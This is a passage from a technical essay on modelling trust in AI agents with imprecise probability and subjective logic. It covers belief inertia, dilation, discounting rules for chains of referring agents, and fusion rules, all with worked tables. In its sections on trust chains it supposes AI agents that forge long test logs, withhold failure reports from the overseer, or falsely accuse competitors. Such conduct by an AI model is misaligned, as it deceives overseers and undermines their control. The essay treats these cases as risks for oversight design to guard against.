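Equal division also makes the result depend on the list of possibilities. If partial success becomes a third possibility, New's pignistic probability of full success drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything more about the agent. A base rate taken from earlier agents doesn't have this problem.

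### When evidence never moves the bounds

A person who knows nothing can't learn if they include every possible starting probability in the set. Suppose reliable agents pass 90% of tests and unreliable agents pass 30%. Eight passes in a row are then 3⁸ = 6,561 times as likely from a reliable agent as from an unreliable one. They raise a starting probability of 0.5 that the agent is reliable to 0.9998, but they raise one in a million to only 0.0065 and one in a billion to only 0.000007.

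However many tests the agent passes or fails, the set includes priors low enough to outweigh the successes and priors high enough to outweigh the failures. The interval is therefore still 0 to 1 after eight tests, and would be after eight thousand. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Walley knew about the problem and regarded it as the natural result of starting with no assumptions. His remedy is to start from a slightly restricted set, which lecture slides from NC State (2022) call "almost vacuous". It allows every base rate but only one value of k. New's interval still starts as 0 to 1, but when k = 2, one passed test raises the lower bound to 1/3.

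If k could be any size, inertia would return. Good's lower bound is 8/(8 + k), which falls to 0.01 if k is 792. An upper limit on k is enough to prevent this, because increasing k never raises the lower bound or reduces the upper bound. Someone who thinks k could be anything from 1 to 8 can use the intervals for k = 8.

Philosophers disagree about whether this fix is legitimate. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. He treats the equivalent of k as a measure of how quickly someone jumps to conclusions, which he thinks is arguably a matter of taste. Vallinder objects that the usual reason for using a set is to include every probability the evidence allows. An empty record doesn't rule out a k of 792, so leaving it out is a subjective choice, and the approach loses much of its advantage over choosing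 a single starting probability. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma.

Vallinder's objection is convincing for someone who knows nothing, but companies that deploy AI agents usually know more. They can estimate both k and c from records on similar agents, and so check whether a value of k like 792 is plausible.

Graders of AI agents, whether people or programs, make mistakes, and this causes a version of the problem that fixing k doesn't solve. A committee member with a base rate extremely close to 0 is almost certain that the agent never succeeds. One real success refutes that belief, but if the grader sometimes marks failures as successes, a recorded success could be a mistake. With a 1% error rate, eight mistakes in a row have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶, but some members have base rates so close to 0 that they still find this explanation more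 likely. The same happens with recorded failures for members with base rates close to 1, so the interval is again 0 to 1 however many tests there are. Excluding extreme base rates, for example by allowing only 0.05 to 0.95, makes learning possible again.

### When a report widens the interval

New evidence can also make an interval wider. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. It occurs when every possible observation would produce a wider interval that contains the old one.

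Suppose exactly half of a vendor's agents are reliable, so the probability that a randomly chosen one is reliable is 0.5. An evaluator who knows the truth will report either "reliable" or "unreliable". The report is true with probability h, whichever kind of agent it is, but nobody knows anything about the evaluator's honesty, so h could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the report is "reliable", the probability that the agent is reliable becomes

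0.5h/(0.5h + 0.5(1 − h)) = h

If the report is "unreliable", the probability becomes 1 − h. Since h could be anything, the interval is 0 to 1 in both cases. The report therefore replaces a precise probability of 0.5 with complete ignorance.

The philosopher Roger White sees this as a sign of a problem with imprecise probability. He argues that if people know their interval will be 0 to 1 whatever they hear, it should be 0 to 1 already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the intervals after the two reports look the same but come from different sets. A committee member who gives h a probability of 0.9 goes to 0.9 after one report and to 0.1 after the other. Both reports are equally likely, so that member's average is still 0.5, as is every other member's.

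The interval leaves out this connection between the agent and the evaluator. If the evaluator later turns out to be always honest, someone who stored the report can conclude that the agent is certainly reliable, but someone who stored only "0 to 1" can't.

Dilation in this example depends on whether h could be 0.5, the value at which the report is uninformative. If h is between 0.4 and 0.9, a report of "reliable" gives 0.4 to 0.9 and a report of "unreliable" gives 0.1 to 0.6, and both intervals contain 0.5. If h is between 0.6 and 0.9, the intervals are 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4, so either report is useful. A company can narrow down h by testing the evaluator on agents whose quality the company already knows.

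Without such checks, it can be better to ignore the report. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, compare this to a doctor who learns a patient's address but has no idea how addresses relate to disease. Suppose 80% of the vendor's agents are reliable. Someone who ignores the evaluator and always predicts "reliable" is wrong 20% of the time. Someone who accepts the dilated interval and guards against the worst case would toss a coin and be wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the information gives the best worst-case result when every connection between it and the truth is possible. If something is known about the connection, the best choice depends on the details.

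Another option is to use a different updating rule, such as Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine belief functions. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) analyses a similar puzzle and finds that Dempster's rule leaves the interval unchanged. In the dishonest evaluator example, the rule keeps the probability at 0.5. Gong and Meng argue that each updating rule assumes something about how the missing information came to be missing, so people can't choose a rule just because its results look more sensible. *Comparative Opinion Loss* (Eva and Stern) shows that effects similar to the loss of opinion with sets of probabilities also occur in a much broader class of theories.

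### Trust and distrust on separate scales

Wide intervals can also result from conflict. If one evaluator puts an agent's success rate at 90% and an equally credible one puts it at 10%, a set that includes both views spans 10% to 90%. Anyone who sees only the interval could think there is hardly any evidence about the agent.

Patricia Victor, Chris Cornelis and Martine De Cock developed a model, originally for recommendation websites, that distinguishes these situations. It uses a trust score t and a distrust score d, each from 0 to 1, which can add up to more than 1. The possible pairs (t, d) form a square with full trust at (1, 0), full distrust at (0, 1), ignorance at (0, 0) and contradiction at (1, 1).

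The square is a bilattice, a structure with two orderings. In the trust ordering, one pair of scores ranks above another if it has at least as much trust and no more distrust. In the knowledge ordering, a pair ranks higher if it has at least as much of both. We can place the four agents in the square with b as the trust score and d as the distrust score. Failing, at (0.2, 0.6), has more trust and more distrust than New, at (0, 0), so the trust ordering doesn't rank them. The knowledge ordering puts Failing higher. Good, at (0.8, 0), ranks above New in both orderings.

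Because b and d never add up to more than 1, opinions fill only half of the square, and the other half is for contradictory evidence. If one evaluator fully trusts an agent and another fully distrusts it, the model can represent this as (1, 1), and an agent known to succeed half the time as (0.5, 0.5). Opinions have no separate value for this contradiction. Weighting the two evaluators equally, with no uncertainty left, gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is also the opinion for the agent known to succeed half the time.

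Victor and her colleagues measure how far a pair is from consistent, complete knowledge by how far t + d is from 1. A sum below 1 means that information is missing, and a sum above 1 means that there is contradiction. However, missing information and contradiction can cancel out. Suppose a designer scores each kind of evidence separately, with t = r/(r + 2) and d = s/(s + 2). Mixed then gets (0.67, 0.67), which counts as contradictory. But an agent with two successes and two failures gets (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 1 and so counts as complete knowledge after only four tests.

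Separate measures for conflict and ignorance avoid this cancellation. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses belief functions to measure both in AI models that answer questions about images. It treats signals inside the network as evidence for or against each possible next word. Conflict is high when strong evidence supports and opposes the same word, and ignorance is high when much of the belief mass stays uncommitted. In tests on four models, made-up content was associated with high conflict, and failures on unfamiliar kinds of input with high ignorance. Compared with strong existing methods, the conflict score was 10.4% better at telling bad outputs from good ones, and the ignorance score was 7.5% better. These results come from internal signals rather than test records, but they are evidence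 that conflict and ignorance can indicate different kinds of failure.

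## How trust passes along a chain of agents

The person or program overseeing a group of AI agents won't have tested all of them. Suppose an overseer puts one agent in charge of a software project, and that agent assigns a bug to a second agent on a third agent's recommendation. The overseer's opinion of the second agent then depends on other agents' reports. Song and Barber describe trust in online networks as passing along connections like these, with some reduction. The size of the reduction should depend on the referrer, the agent that makes the recommendation.

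Functional trust is an opinion about an agent's ability to do a particular job, and referral trust is an opinion about its ability to recommend others. Škorić and colleagues explain that in a valid chain, the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. Each kind needs its own record, because an agent that repairs bugs well may be a poor judge of other agents' repairs. A success in a referral record is a recommendation that turned out to be right, so someone has to check the outcome afterward.

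### Three rules for discounting a report

Discounting means weakening a report according to one's trust in the referrer. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, define three ways to do it. The published labels are confusing. In that paper, from 2006, "uncertainty favouring" means multiplying by the referrer's belief b, but in 2015 Jøsang and colleagues used the same label for multiplying by the projected probability P. It is clearer to name the rules by what they do. Below, (b, d, u) is the reported opinion about a worker, and the small r marks the overseer's opinion about the referrer:

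- Weighting by b gives (bᵣb, bᵣd, 1 − bᵣ(b + d)).
- Weighting by P gives (Pᵣb, Pᵣd, 1 − Pᵣ(b + d)).
- Reversal gives (bᵣb + dᵣd, bᵣd + dᵣb, uᵣ + (bᵣ + dᵣ)u). Distrust in the referrer turns its praise into disbelief and its warnings into belief.

All three rules keep the base rate of the reported opinion.

Suppose the records of New, Mixed, Failing and Good now count recommendations instead of repairs, so Failing was right twice and wrong six times. Each of them vouches for the same worker, which passed eight repair tests out of eight and has the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2). All base rates are 0.5. The overseer ends up with these opinions about the worker:

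| Referrer | Opinion about the referrer | Weighting by b | Weighting by P | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.40, 0, 0.60) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Mixed | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.32, 0, 0.68) | (0.40, 0, 0.60) | (0.32, 0.32, 0.36) |
| Failing | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.16, 0, 0.84) | (0.24, 0, 0.76) | (0.16, 0.48, 0.36) |
| Good | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.64, 0, 0.36) | (0.72, 0, 0.28) | (0.64, 0, 0.36) |

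When recommendations are weighted by b, New's has no effect, but Failing's raises the worker's projected probability from 0.50 to 0.58. An agent that was wrong three times out of four therefore has more influence than one that nobody has checked. A trust score that starts at 0 has the same problem. Since P = b + a·u, weighting by b is the same as weighting by P with a base rate of 0, so both methods treat every referrer as worthless until it has a record.

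Weighting by b also erases the difference between an unknown referrer, (0, 0, 1), and a wholly distrusted one, (0, 1, 0). Both have b = 0, so both leave the overseer with the vacuous opinion about the worker. But if the referrer is unknown, checking a few of its past recommendations might make the report useful, whereas if it is a known bad judge, it makes more sense to test the worker or ask someone else. To keep that choice open, the overseer has to store the original report and the referrer's record alongside the discounted opinion.

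Weighting by P gives unknown referrers some credit. Jøsang and colleagues motivate it with the example of a stranger who arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person she meets for a good car mechanic. She hears that David is cheap but sometimes careless, while Eric costs more and always does a perfect job. Most people would go to Eric, but weighting by b would leave her completely ignorant about which mechanic is better, because she has no evidence about the person she asked.

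If a report is either sound or worthless, the right weight for a single report is P, the probability that it is sound. This is Pearl's argument about the gambler's coin again, so treating New and Mixed alike is correct here. As before, the tie depends on the base rate, and at 0.25 New would tie with Failing instead.

A high base rate can also make the result look better supported than it is. In Jøsang and colleagues' example, the stranger assumes that 99% of citizens give sound advice, and the first one she meets recommends something with complete certainty. Her derived opinion is (0.99, 0, 0.01), as if she had seen 198 successful tests, though she has seen none. The 0.99 is reasonable if the citizens really are that honest, but the uncertainty of 0.01 doesn't show that the 0.99 comes from an assumption. If ten such strangers pass the recommendation along, it still arrives with a belief of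 0.90. Jøsang and colleagues suggest using this rule only for the last referrer in a chain and consider weighting by b the safe, conservative choice.

### Noise and deception

If a distrusted referrer's advice is noise, the listener should end up with the vacuous opinion. A referrer that picks its verdicts at random is as likely to praise a bad worker as a good one, so its praise is not evidence. But if the advice is deceptive, ignoring it wastes good evidence. Suppose a referrer, like the evaluator in the previous section, is equally accurate about good and bad workers. If it is right with probability q, its praise multiplies the odds that the worker is reliable by q/(1 − q), which is 9 when q is 0.9 and 1/9 when q is 0.1. A referrer that is wrong nine times out of ten is therefore as informative as one that is right nine times out of ten, as long as the listener reverses its verdicts.

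Reversal uses that evidence, so in the table Failing's praise lowers the worker's projected probability from 0.50 to 0.34. Jøsang and colleagues compare the rule to the saying "your enemy's enemy is your friend". They recommend it only in situations where it is plausible, and doubt that it makes sense in chains of more than two links.

A poor referral record is rarely enough to justify reversing an AI agent's advice. If an agent is right in only two of eight referrals, that could be chance, since someone tossing a coin would do that badly or worse 14% of the time. An agent that recommends every worker would also be right about twice in eight if only a quarter of workers are reliable. Its praise is uninformative because it would praise any worker, and separate records for praise and warnings would reveal this. A deceiver that knows the overseer reverses its advice can also adapt, by praising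 a good worker to get that worker rejected.

Reversal can create conflict where there was none. Mixed was right half the time, so its recommendations may be no better than coin tosses. When Mixed praises a worker that never failed a test, reversal gives the overseer the opinion (0.32, 0.32, 0.36), with a dissonance of 0.64.

Guha and colleagues point out that distrust can also be read as adding up along a chain. If one person distrusts a second, who distrusts a third, the first person may conclude that the second has poor judgment and the third must be even worse. Under reversal, the two distrusts would cancel out instead. Repeated reversal also leads a user to distrust himself when the links in a loop back to him include an odd number of distrusts.

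They compared ways of handling distrust on data from Epinions, where users could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which led to attempts to game the system, and it introduced distrust partly in response. The data covered 131,829 users, and 85% of the links between them were trust. Guha and colleagues hid one link at a time, for 3,250 links, and tried to predict from the rest whether it was trust or distrust. They tested 81 combinations of methods, with three treatments of distrust:

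- "Trust only" ignores distrust completely.
- "One-step distrust" accepts trusted users' warnings but ignores the opinions of distrusted users, much like weighting by b.
- "Propagated distrust" treats distrust as negative trust, so two distrusts in a row make trust, as in reversal.

Always guessing "trust" would be right about 85% of the time on the full sample. Guha and colleagues therefore also measured errors on a set of 498 trust and 498 distrust links, where this guess is wrong half the time. The table shows the errors on that set for the combination of settings that did best overall. It compares direct chains alone with several kinds of inference used together, including the inference that people who trust the same person will agree about others.

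| Treatment of distrust | Direct chains only | Several kinds of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| One-step distrust | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Propagated distrust | 20.6% | 18.0% |

The 14.7% error was the lowest of any combination tested. On the full sample, the same combination had an error of 6.4%, compared with 7.7% without distrust information. This suggests that on Epinions, distrusted users' opinions were closer to noise than to reversed advice.

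The evidence is weaker for direct chains alone. The gap between 17.5% and 16.2% is about 13 links, which could be chance. With another way of combining short and long chains, ignoring distrust did better than one-step distrust on the balanced set (16.3% against 20.5%) but worse on the full sample (18.9% against 9.8%). The study also can't show how to treat a referrer like New, because it recorded each link only as trust or distrust, with no count of the experiences behind it.

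### How warnings fade

Weighting by b and weighting by P both pull the worker's projected probability towards its base rate. If w is the weight, the new value is

a + w·(P − a)

In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, a report has a projected probability of 0.50 and a base rate of 0.25. Giving the report a weight of 0.5 produces a result of 0.375, halfway between the two. In a chain of referrers, the weights multiply.

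Suppose the worker is now Failing, with its original record of two successful repairs and six failures. A tester reports this record, and it reaches the overseer through a chain of referrers who each have b = 0.8, like Good. With weighting by b, the opinion changes like this:

| Referrers | Opinion about Failing | P if a = 0.5 | P if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
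| 1 | (0.16, 0.48, 0.36) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.13, 0.38, 0.49) | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.31, 0.59) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 6 | (0.05, 0.16, 0.79) | 0.45 | 0.68 |

After three referrers, about half of the disbelief is gone, although none of them has ever given bad advice. Praise fades at the same rate, so after enough links a good worker and a bad one look alike. If the base rate is high, this favors bad workers. At a base rate of 0.8, an overseer who approves any agent with a projected probability above 0.5 would reject Failing if the report came through one referrer but approve it if the report came through two.

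When agents hire other agents in a chain, those closest to the failures know most about them, but the person at the top, who has the authority to stop the work, gets the weakest version of the warning. If that person sees the full opinion, they can at least notice that uncertainty has risen from 0.20 to 0.59 and ask for more tests, but they can't see that rise from P alone. Jøsang and colleagues themselves call the value of long trust chains debatable.

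One remedy is to send failure reports directly to the overseer. If the tester records every result in a log that the overseer can read, the overseer discounts the results only according to its trust in the tester. With b = 0.8 for the tester, the overseer's opinion is (0.16, 0.48, 0.36) however many agents are in between. Those agents can still carry the log, as long as the overseer can verify that nobody has altered it, for example with a digital signature. Delivering the log takes no judgment, so the overseer has no reason to discount it for the carriers' judgment. A direct log also helps if a managing agent withholds failure reports, which discounting can't correct because it only weakens reports that arrive.

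The drawback of direct reporting is that the overseer may have only the vacuous opinion about the tester, even if an agent in the middle of the chain has worked with it for months. Under weighting by b, the direct report would then have no effect. Direct reporting works best if the overseer keeps referral records on the testers, which are usually fewer than the workers. It also gives the overseer more reports to read, so it may be sensible to send only failures directly and pass praise through the chain. In that case the overseer also needs the total number of tests, since six failures in eight tests are worse than six in 800.

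Another option is to discount praise but not warnings. Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, describe a rule that does this, which they call naïve and credit to an anonymous reviewer:

(bᵣb, dᵣb + d, uᵣb + u)

The reported disbelief d passes along the chain unchanged. After three referrers, each trusted with b = 0.8 and no disbelief, the opinion about Failing is (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), and its projected probability is 0.25 at a base rate of 0.5. But as Cerutti and colleagues note, if any source is certain that something is false, the listener becomes certain too, however little it trusts that source. A malicious agent could therefore get every competitor blocked by reporting (0, 1, 0) for each.

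### Discounting the evidence instead of the opinion

Škorić and colleagues trace some of these difficulties to a mismatch in subjective logic. When it combines two opinions, it adds up test counts, but when it discounts an opinion, it multiplies beliefs. A belief can't exceed 1 however long the record behind it, so weighting by b puts a ceiling on how much evidence gets through. Suppose Good reports that a worker failed 8,000 tests and passed none. The report is close to (0, 1, 0), so the discounted opinion is close to (0, 0.8, 0.2), which is what the overseer would get from eight failures. After three such referrers, the 8,000 failures count for about two. (For a referrer that has never been wrong, the ceiling is its own number of successes. The paper puts it at a quarter of that, but its own conversion between opinions and counts gives the full number.)

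The mismatch also makes results depend on how a referrer packages its evidence. In the paper's example, Alice's opinion about Bob's advice is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Bob runs experiments on whether chocolate has medicinal qualities, and reaches (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) from Monday's results and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) from Tuesday's. Alice can proceed in two ways:

- If she discounts each day's opinion and then combines them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345).
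- If Bob combines the two days first and she discounts the result, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449).

The first result corresponds to 3.8 experiments and the second to 2.5, even though the evidence is the same, so discounting does not distribute over combination.

A referrer can inflate an overseer's belief in a worker by splitting one report into several. If Failing reports the worker's eight passed tests all at once, the overseer's belief in the worker is 0.16. If it sends eight separate reports of one passed test each, and the overseer discounts each one before combining them, the belief is 0.36.

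Škorić and colleagues' alternative is evidence-based subjective logic, which discounts the counts. A trust function g turns the opinion about the referrer into a number from 0 to 1, and the listener accepts that fraction of the reported successes and failures:

r′ = g·r, s′ = g·s

Written in terms of the reported opinion, the result is

(g·b, g·d, u) / (g·(b + d) + u)

where the division applies to all three numbers. Packaging no longer matters. With g = 0.6, Alice gets (0.36, 0.51, 0.13) whether Bob combines his results first or not. Belief and disbelief also stay in the same ratio, so a record that is three-quarters failures is still three-quarters failures after any number of links.

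The paper leaves open the choice of g, which should approach 1 for a fully trusted referrer and 0 for a fully distrusted one. The simplest choice is g = b. Failing's report of eight passed tests then counts as 1.6 passed tests, which gives the overseer the opinion (0.44, 0, 0.56) about the worker, while New's report still counts for nothing. If g = P instead, New's report counts as four passed tests and gives (0.67, 0, 0.33). Changing what gets multiplied therefore doesn't determine how to treat an unknown referrer. As long as g is a single number, some unknown referrers will get the same weight as some tested ones.

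Škorić and colleagues compared the rules on a small made-up network in which a user wants to know about a claim. Only the last user in the network has direct evidence, with 10 observations for the claim and 90 against. Of the referrers along the way, the first was right 400 times out of 700, the next was right 10 times out of 15, several were right 500 times out of 500, and the one with the direct evidence was right 5 times out of 10. In a second version, the observations against the claim increase to 900.

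| | 10 for, 90 against | 10 for, 900 against |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observer's own opinion | (0.098, 0.882, 0.020) | (0.011, 0.987, 0.002) |
| After weighting by b | (0.014, 0.123, 0.863) | (0.002, 0.137, 0.861) |
| After scaling evidence with g = b | (0.095, 0.859, 0.046) | (0.011, 0.984, 0.005) |

With weighting by b, the warning almost disappears, and ten times as much evidence against the claim barely changes the result. (One link was removed for this method to avoid counting the same evidence twice.) With scaled evidence, almost all of the warning remains.

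Škorić and colleagues prefer the scaled result, but it also has a weakness. The user accepts about 42% of the evidence, almost exactly the direct observer's b of 5/12. The earlier referrers have practically no influence, even though the first was wrong 300 times out of 700. Long records later in the chain hide how unreliable the early links are. Doubt about the first two referrers cuts a record of 500 correct recommendations to about 270, but b for that record only drops from 0.996 to 0.993.

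The two rules suit different kinds of failure. Weighting by b fits a report that may be entirely made up, like the vendor's log in the previous section. A forger can claim 8,000 tests as easily as eight, so no number of claimed tests should make the overseer nearly certain. Scaling the evidence fits an honest but careless referrer who loses or spoils some share of the results. A long log from such a referrer should still be convincing. Because AI agents can produce long, plausible logs with almost no effort, weighting by b is safer unless the overseer can check a sample of the results.

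Scaling has a clear advantage in networks with loops, where agents rate each other in circles, because referral opinions only determine how much evidence gets through and never become part of the evidence about the worker. Škorić and colleagues tried the method on data from the file-sharing program Tribler, with 10,364 users whom they grouped into 200 clusters. Repeated calculation settled after 47 rounds with g = b, while a simple version based on weighting by b had not settled after 1,000. This shows the method is practical, but not that its results are accurate. The researchers say they had no true answer to compare the results with, and they left attacks such as false accusations for future work.

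### Testing the rules against known answers

In a simulation, each agent's true reliability is known. Cerutti and colleagues set up networks of 50 agents, each with its own randomly chosen probability of answering truthfully. Every agent first asked each of its contacts the same question between 2 and 29 times. It already knew the answer, so it could form an opinion of each contact from the share of true answers. One agent then explored the network by asking its contacts for their opinions of agents it had never met, then asking those agents about others, and so on. An agent that didn't answer truthfully gave a random opinion instead. They generated ten networks at each of five levels of connectedness and ran 25 explorations of each network, or 1,250 in total.

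They compared weighting by b with the naïve rule and three others based on the geometry of the opinion triangle. All four meet requirements that weighting by b does not. One requirement is that if a source is completely certain that something is true, the listener should believe it exactly as much as they trust the source. If Failing is completely certain that a worker is reliable, the listener's opinion about the worker is then (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). This turns distrust in the referrer into distrust in the worker, as reversal also does in this case. That result is hard to justify if bad advice is noise.

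The best of the new rules was slightly more accurate in projected probability than weighting by b, with a median distance from the true value of 0.141 compared with 0.144. The other three were slightly or clearly worse than weighting by b, with the weakest at 0.163 compared with 0.145. When Cerutti and colleagues instead measured the distance between points in the opinion triangle, the best rule led by much more, with a median of 0.415 compared with 0.585.

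The reported improvements of 5% and 56% come from a statistical test that ranks the differences between paired results, so they reflect how consistently one rule outperformed the other. The median errors fell by about 2% and 29%.

The larger improvement is weak evidence of better accuracy, because the true opinion in this experiment always has u = 0. For an agent that tells the truth half the time, the true opinion is (0.5, 0.5, 0). An explorer with the vacuous opinion about that agent has the right projected probability but is 1.22 away in the triangle, where the largest possible distance is 1.41. The measure therefore penalizes rules for representing ignorance. The new rules also combined reports by taking a weighted average instead of adding up evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of any difference came from discounting.

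The simulated agents were also simpler than real ones in two ways. Their false reports were random, so it was right to ignore a distrusted referrer and wrong to reverse its advice. A single probability of telling the truth also determined both how good an agent was and how well it judged others, so functional trust and referral trust were the same. Agents that work well but judge badly, or that lie consistently about their competitors, could change how the rules rank.

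## How reports from several sources are combined

An overseer often has several reports about the same agent, for example from two testers, an earlier client and a grading program. The overseer discounts each report according to its trust in the source, then combines the results into one opinion, a step called fusion. The right fusion rule depends on how the reports were produced, especially whether they rest on the same evidence.

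### Adding, averaging and multiplying

Cumulative fusion adds up the counts. If two testers ran different tests, the combined record has r₁ + r₂ successes and s₁ + s₂ failures. In terms of the two opinions, this is

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

and d follows the same formula as b. Each belief is multiplied by the other report's uncertainty, so the longer record has more influence. A vacuous report adds nothing to either count and therefore changes nothing.

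In *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion*, Jøsang, Costa and Blasch recommend this rule for independent observations that accumulate. Their example is a mobile network operator that records where a subscriber goes. With more observations, the operator can tell more precisely how often the subscriber visits each place, but not where the subscriber is right now.

Averaging fusion takes the average of the counts instead of the sum:

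b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

Averaging is meant for sources that saw the same evidence, such as the members of a jury. Adding jurors doesn't add evidence, so it shouldn't reduce uncertainty. But averaging in a vacuous report increases uncertainty. If one tester saw eight passes, (0.8, 0, 0.2), and another source has no evidence, the average is four passes, or about (0.67, 0, 0.33). With three vacuous reports, it is two passes, or (0.5, 0, 0.5). A source with no evidence, like a juror who slept through the trial, doesn't meet the assumption that all sources saw the same evidence, so the overseer should leave its report out.

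Averaging reports one at a time can also give a different result from averaging them all at once. Averaging the eight passes with one empty report and then with another gives two passes, while averaging all three reports together gives 2.67.

Dempster's rule multiplies masses. It pairs each part of one report (reliable, unreliable or "either") with each part of the other and gives the pair the product of the two masses. Compatible pairs support whatever they have in common. For example, "reliable" and "either" together support "reliable". The incompatible pairs add up to the conflict K, which the rule discards, and dividing by 1 − K makes the remaining masses add up to 1 again:

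K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/(1 − K)

u = u₁u₂/(1 − K)

As with cumulative fusion, a vacuous report does not change the result. The rule suits independent sources and a question with one fixed answer. For example, if two neighbouring base stations detect a phone at the same moment, the phone must be where their areas overlap.

Cumulative fusion suits test records better than Dempster's rule does. Suppose ten testers each run eight different tests on an agent, and each sees five successes and three failures. Cumulative fusion gives about (0.61, 0.37, 0.02), which is close to the pass rate of 0.625. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.97, because it treats each tester's small majority of successes as further support for a single answer. But an agent that fails three tests in eight doesn't have a 97% chance of succeeding at its next task. Dempster's rule is better suited to questions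 with a single answer, such as whether a vendor's log is genuine.

### What happens to conflict

Suppose two testers report on the same agent, one giving (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the other (0.8, 0, 0.2). These match the earlier records of Failing and Good.

| Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Separate conflict mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | none |
| Averaging | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | none |
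| Dempster | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | none (discards 0.48) |
| Smets, unnormalised | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Yager | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 | none |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | none |

Dempster's rule gives the lowest uncertainty of the rules that don't keep a separate conflict mass, even though it discards 0.48 of the total mass. Smets's version skips the division and leaves that 0.48 on the empty set, which contains no possibilities. *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2026) uses this mass to measure conflict between sources.

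However, the conflict mass is a poor measure of disagreement between testers. Two identical reports of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) produce a conflict mass of 0.32, because each report's belief counts as conflicting with the other's disbelief. The mass also never falls as reports come in. For the ten testers who all saw five successes and three failures, it reaches 0.97, although they agree completely. Comparing sources' records directly is a better way to find out whether they disagree.

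Ronald Yager's rule from 1987 moves the conflicting mass to "either". *InfoGatherer* (2026), a system in which a language model asks users questions, uses this rule so that contradictory answers don't make the system overconfident. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) uses it because the division in Dempster's rule makes training unstable when conflict is high. But the rule makes conflict look like ignorance, since an uncertainty of 0.52 normally means fewer than two tests, while these testers ran sixteen.

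Consensus and compromise fusion has a similar effect, keeping the belief that both reports share and moving much of the rest to uncertainty. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch illustrate it with two witnesses to the Kennedy murder, one certain that Oswald did it and the other certain that he didn't. Total uncertainty is a reasonable answer there because one witness must be right and nobody knows which. Agent testing is different, because two testers can get different results and both be right.

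### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known argument against Dempster's rule. One doctor thinks a patient has meningitis with probability 0.99 and a brain tumour with probability 0.01. A second doctor thinks the patient has a concussion with probability 0.99 and a tumour with probability 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and divides by 0.0001, which gives the tumour a probability of 1, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

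One reply is that the rule combines constraints instead of evidence. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch compare the rule to two people choosing a film. Each can veto films, so if only one is acceptable to both, they will see it, however little either likes it. On this view, Zadeh's doctors have vetoed each other's main diagnosis, leaving only the tumour.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a situation in which Dempster's rule gives exactly the right probabilities. One source supports a claim and another opposes it. Each source either has decisive evidence, and is therefore right, or has no useful evidence. They can't both have decisive evidence, so the paper's simulation redraws any case where they do. When the supporting source had a 0.8 probability of having decisive evidence and the opposing source had a 0.3 probability, the supporting source alone had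 it in 73.6% of the remaining cases. Dempster's rule gives 73.7%.

Both replies give conditions under which the rule is right, but neither makes it suitable for Zadeh's doctors. When two experts contradict each other this strongly, it is far more likely that one of them is wrong than that the diagnosis they each gave 1% is correct. The overseer can allow for this before combining the reports. If each report has a 10% chance of being worthless, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour only 0.01.

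Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, argue that the problem doesn't depend on high conflict. Their example can be restated with three grades, full success, partial success and failure. One evaluator rules out failure, putting 0.6 on full success and 0.4 on "full or partial". Another puts 0.3 on failure, 0.5 on "full or partial" and 0.2 on all three grades together. Dempster's rule gives exactly the first evaluator's opinion, and would do so even if the second evaluator put 0.9 on failure. Tchamova and Dezert call this dictatorial power. Their preferred rule, PCR5, redistributes conflicting mass to the claims that produced it, in proportion to their masses, and leaves 0.11 on failure.

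This is a serious risk if an evaluator can declare failure impossible, but an overseer can avoid it by rejecting dogmatic opinions (those with u = 0).

### Counting the same evidence twice

Cumulative fusion goes wrong when reports that look independent come from the same source. Jøsang and colleagues call the result mass hysteria. In their example, an agent A has the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) about some claim, equivalent to seven successes and one failure. It tells six other agents, who also tell one another. The last, G, hears from all the others. Every agent's opinion of every other agent's advice is also (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

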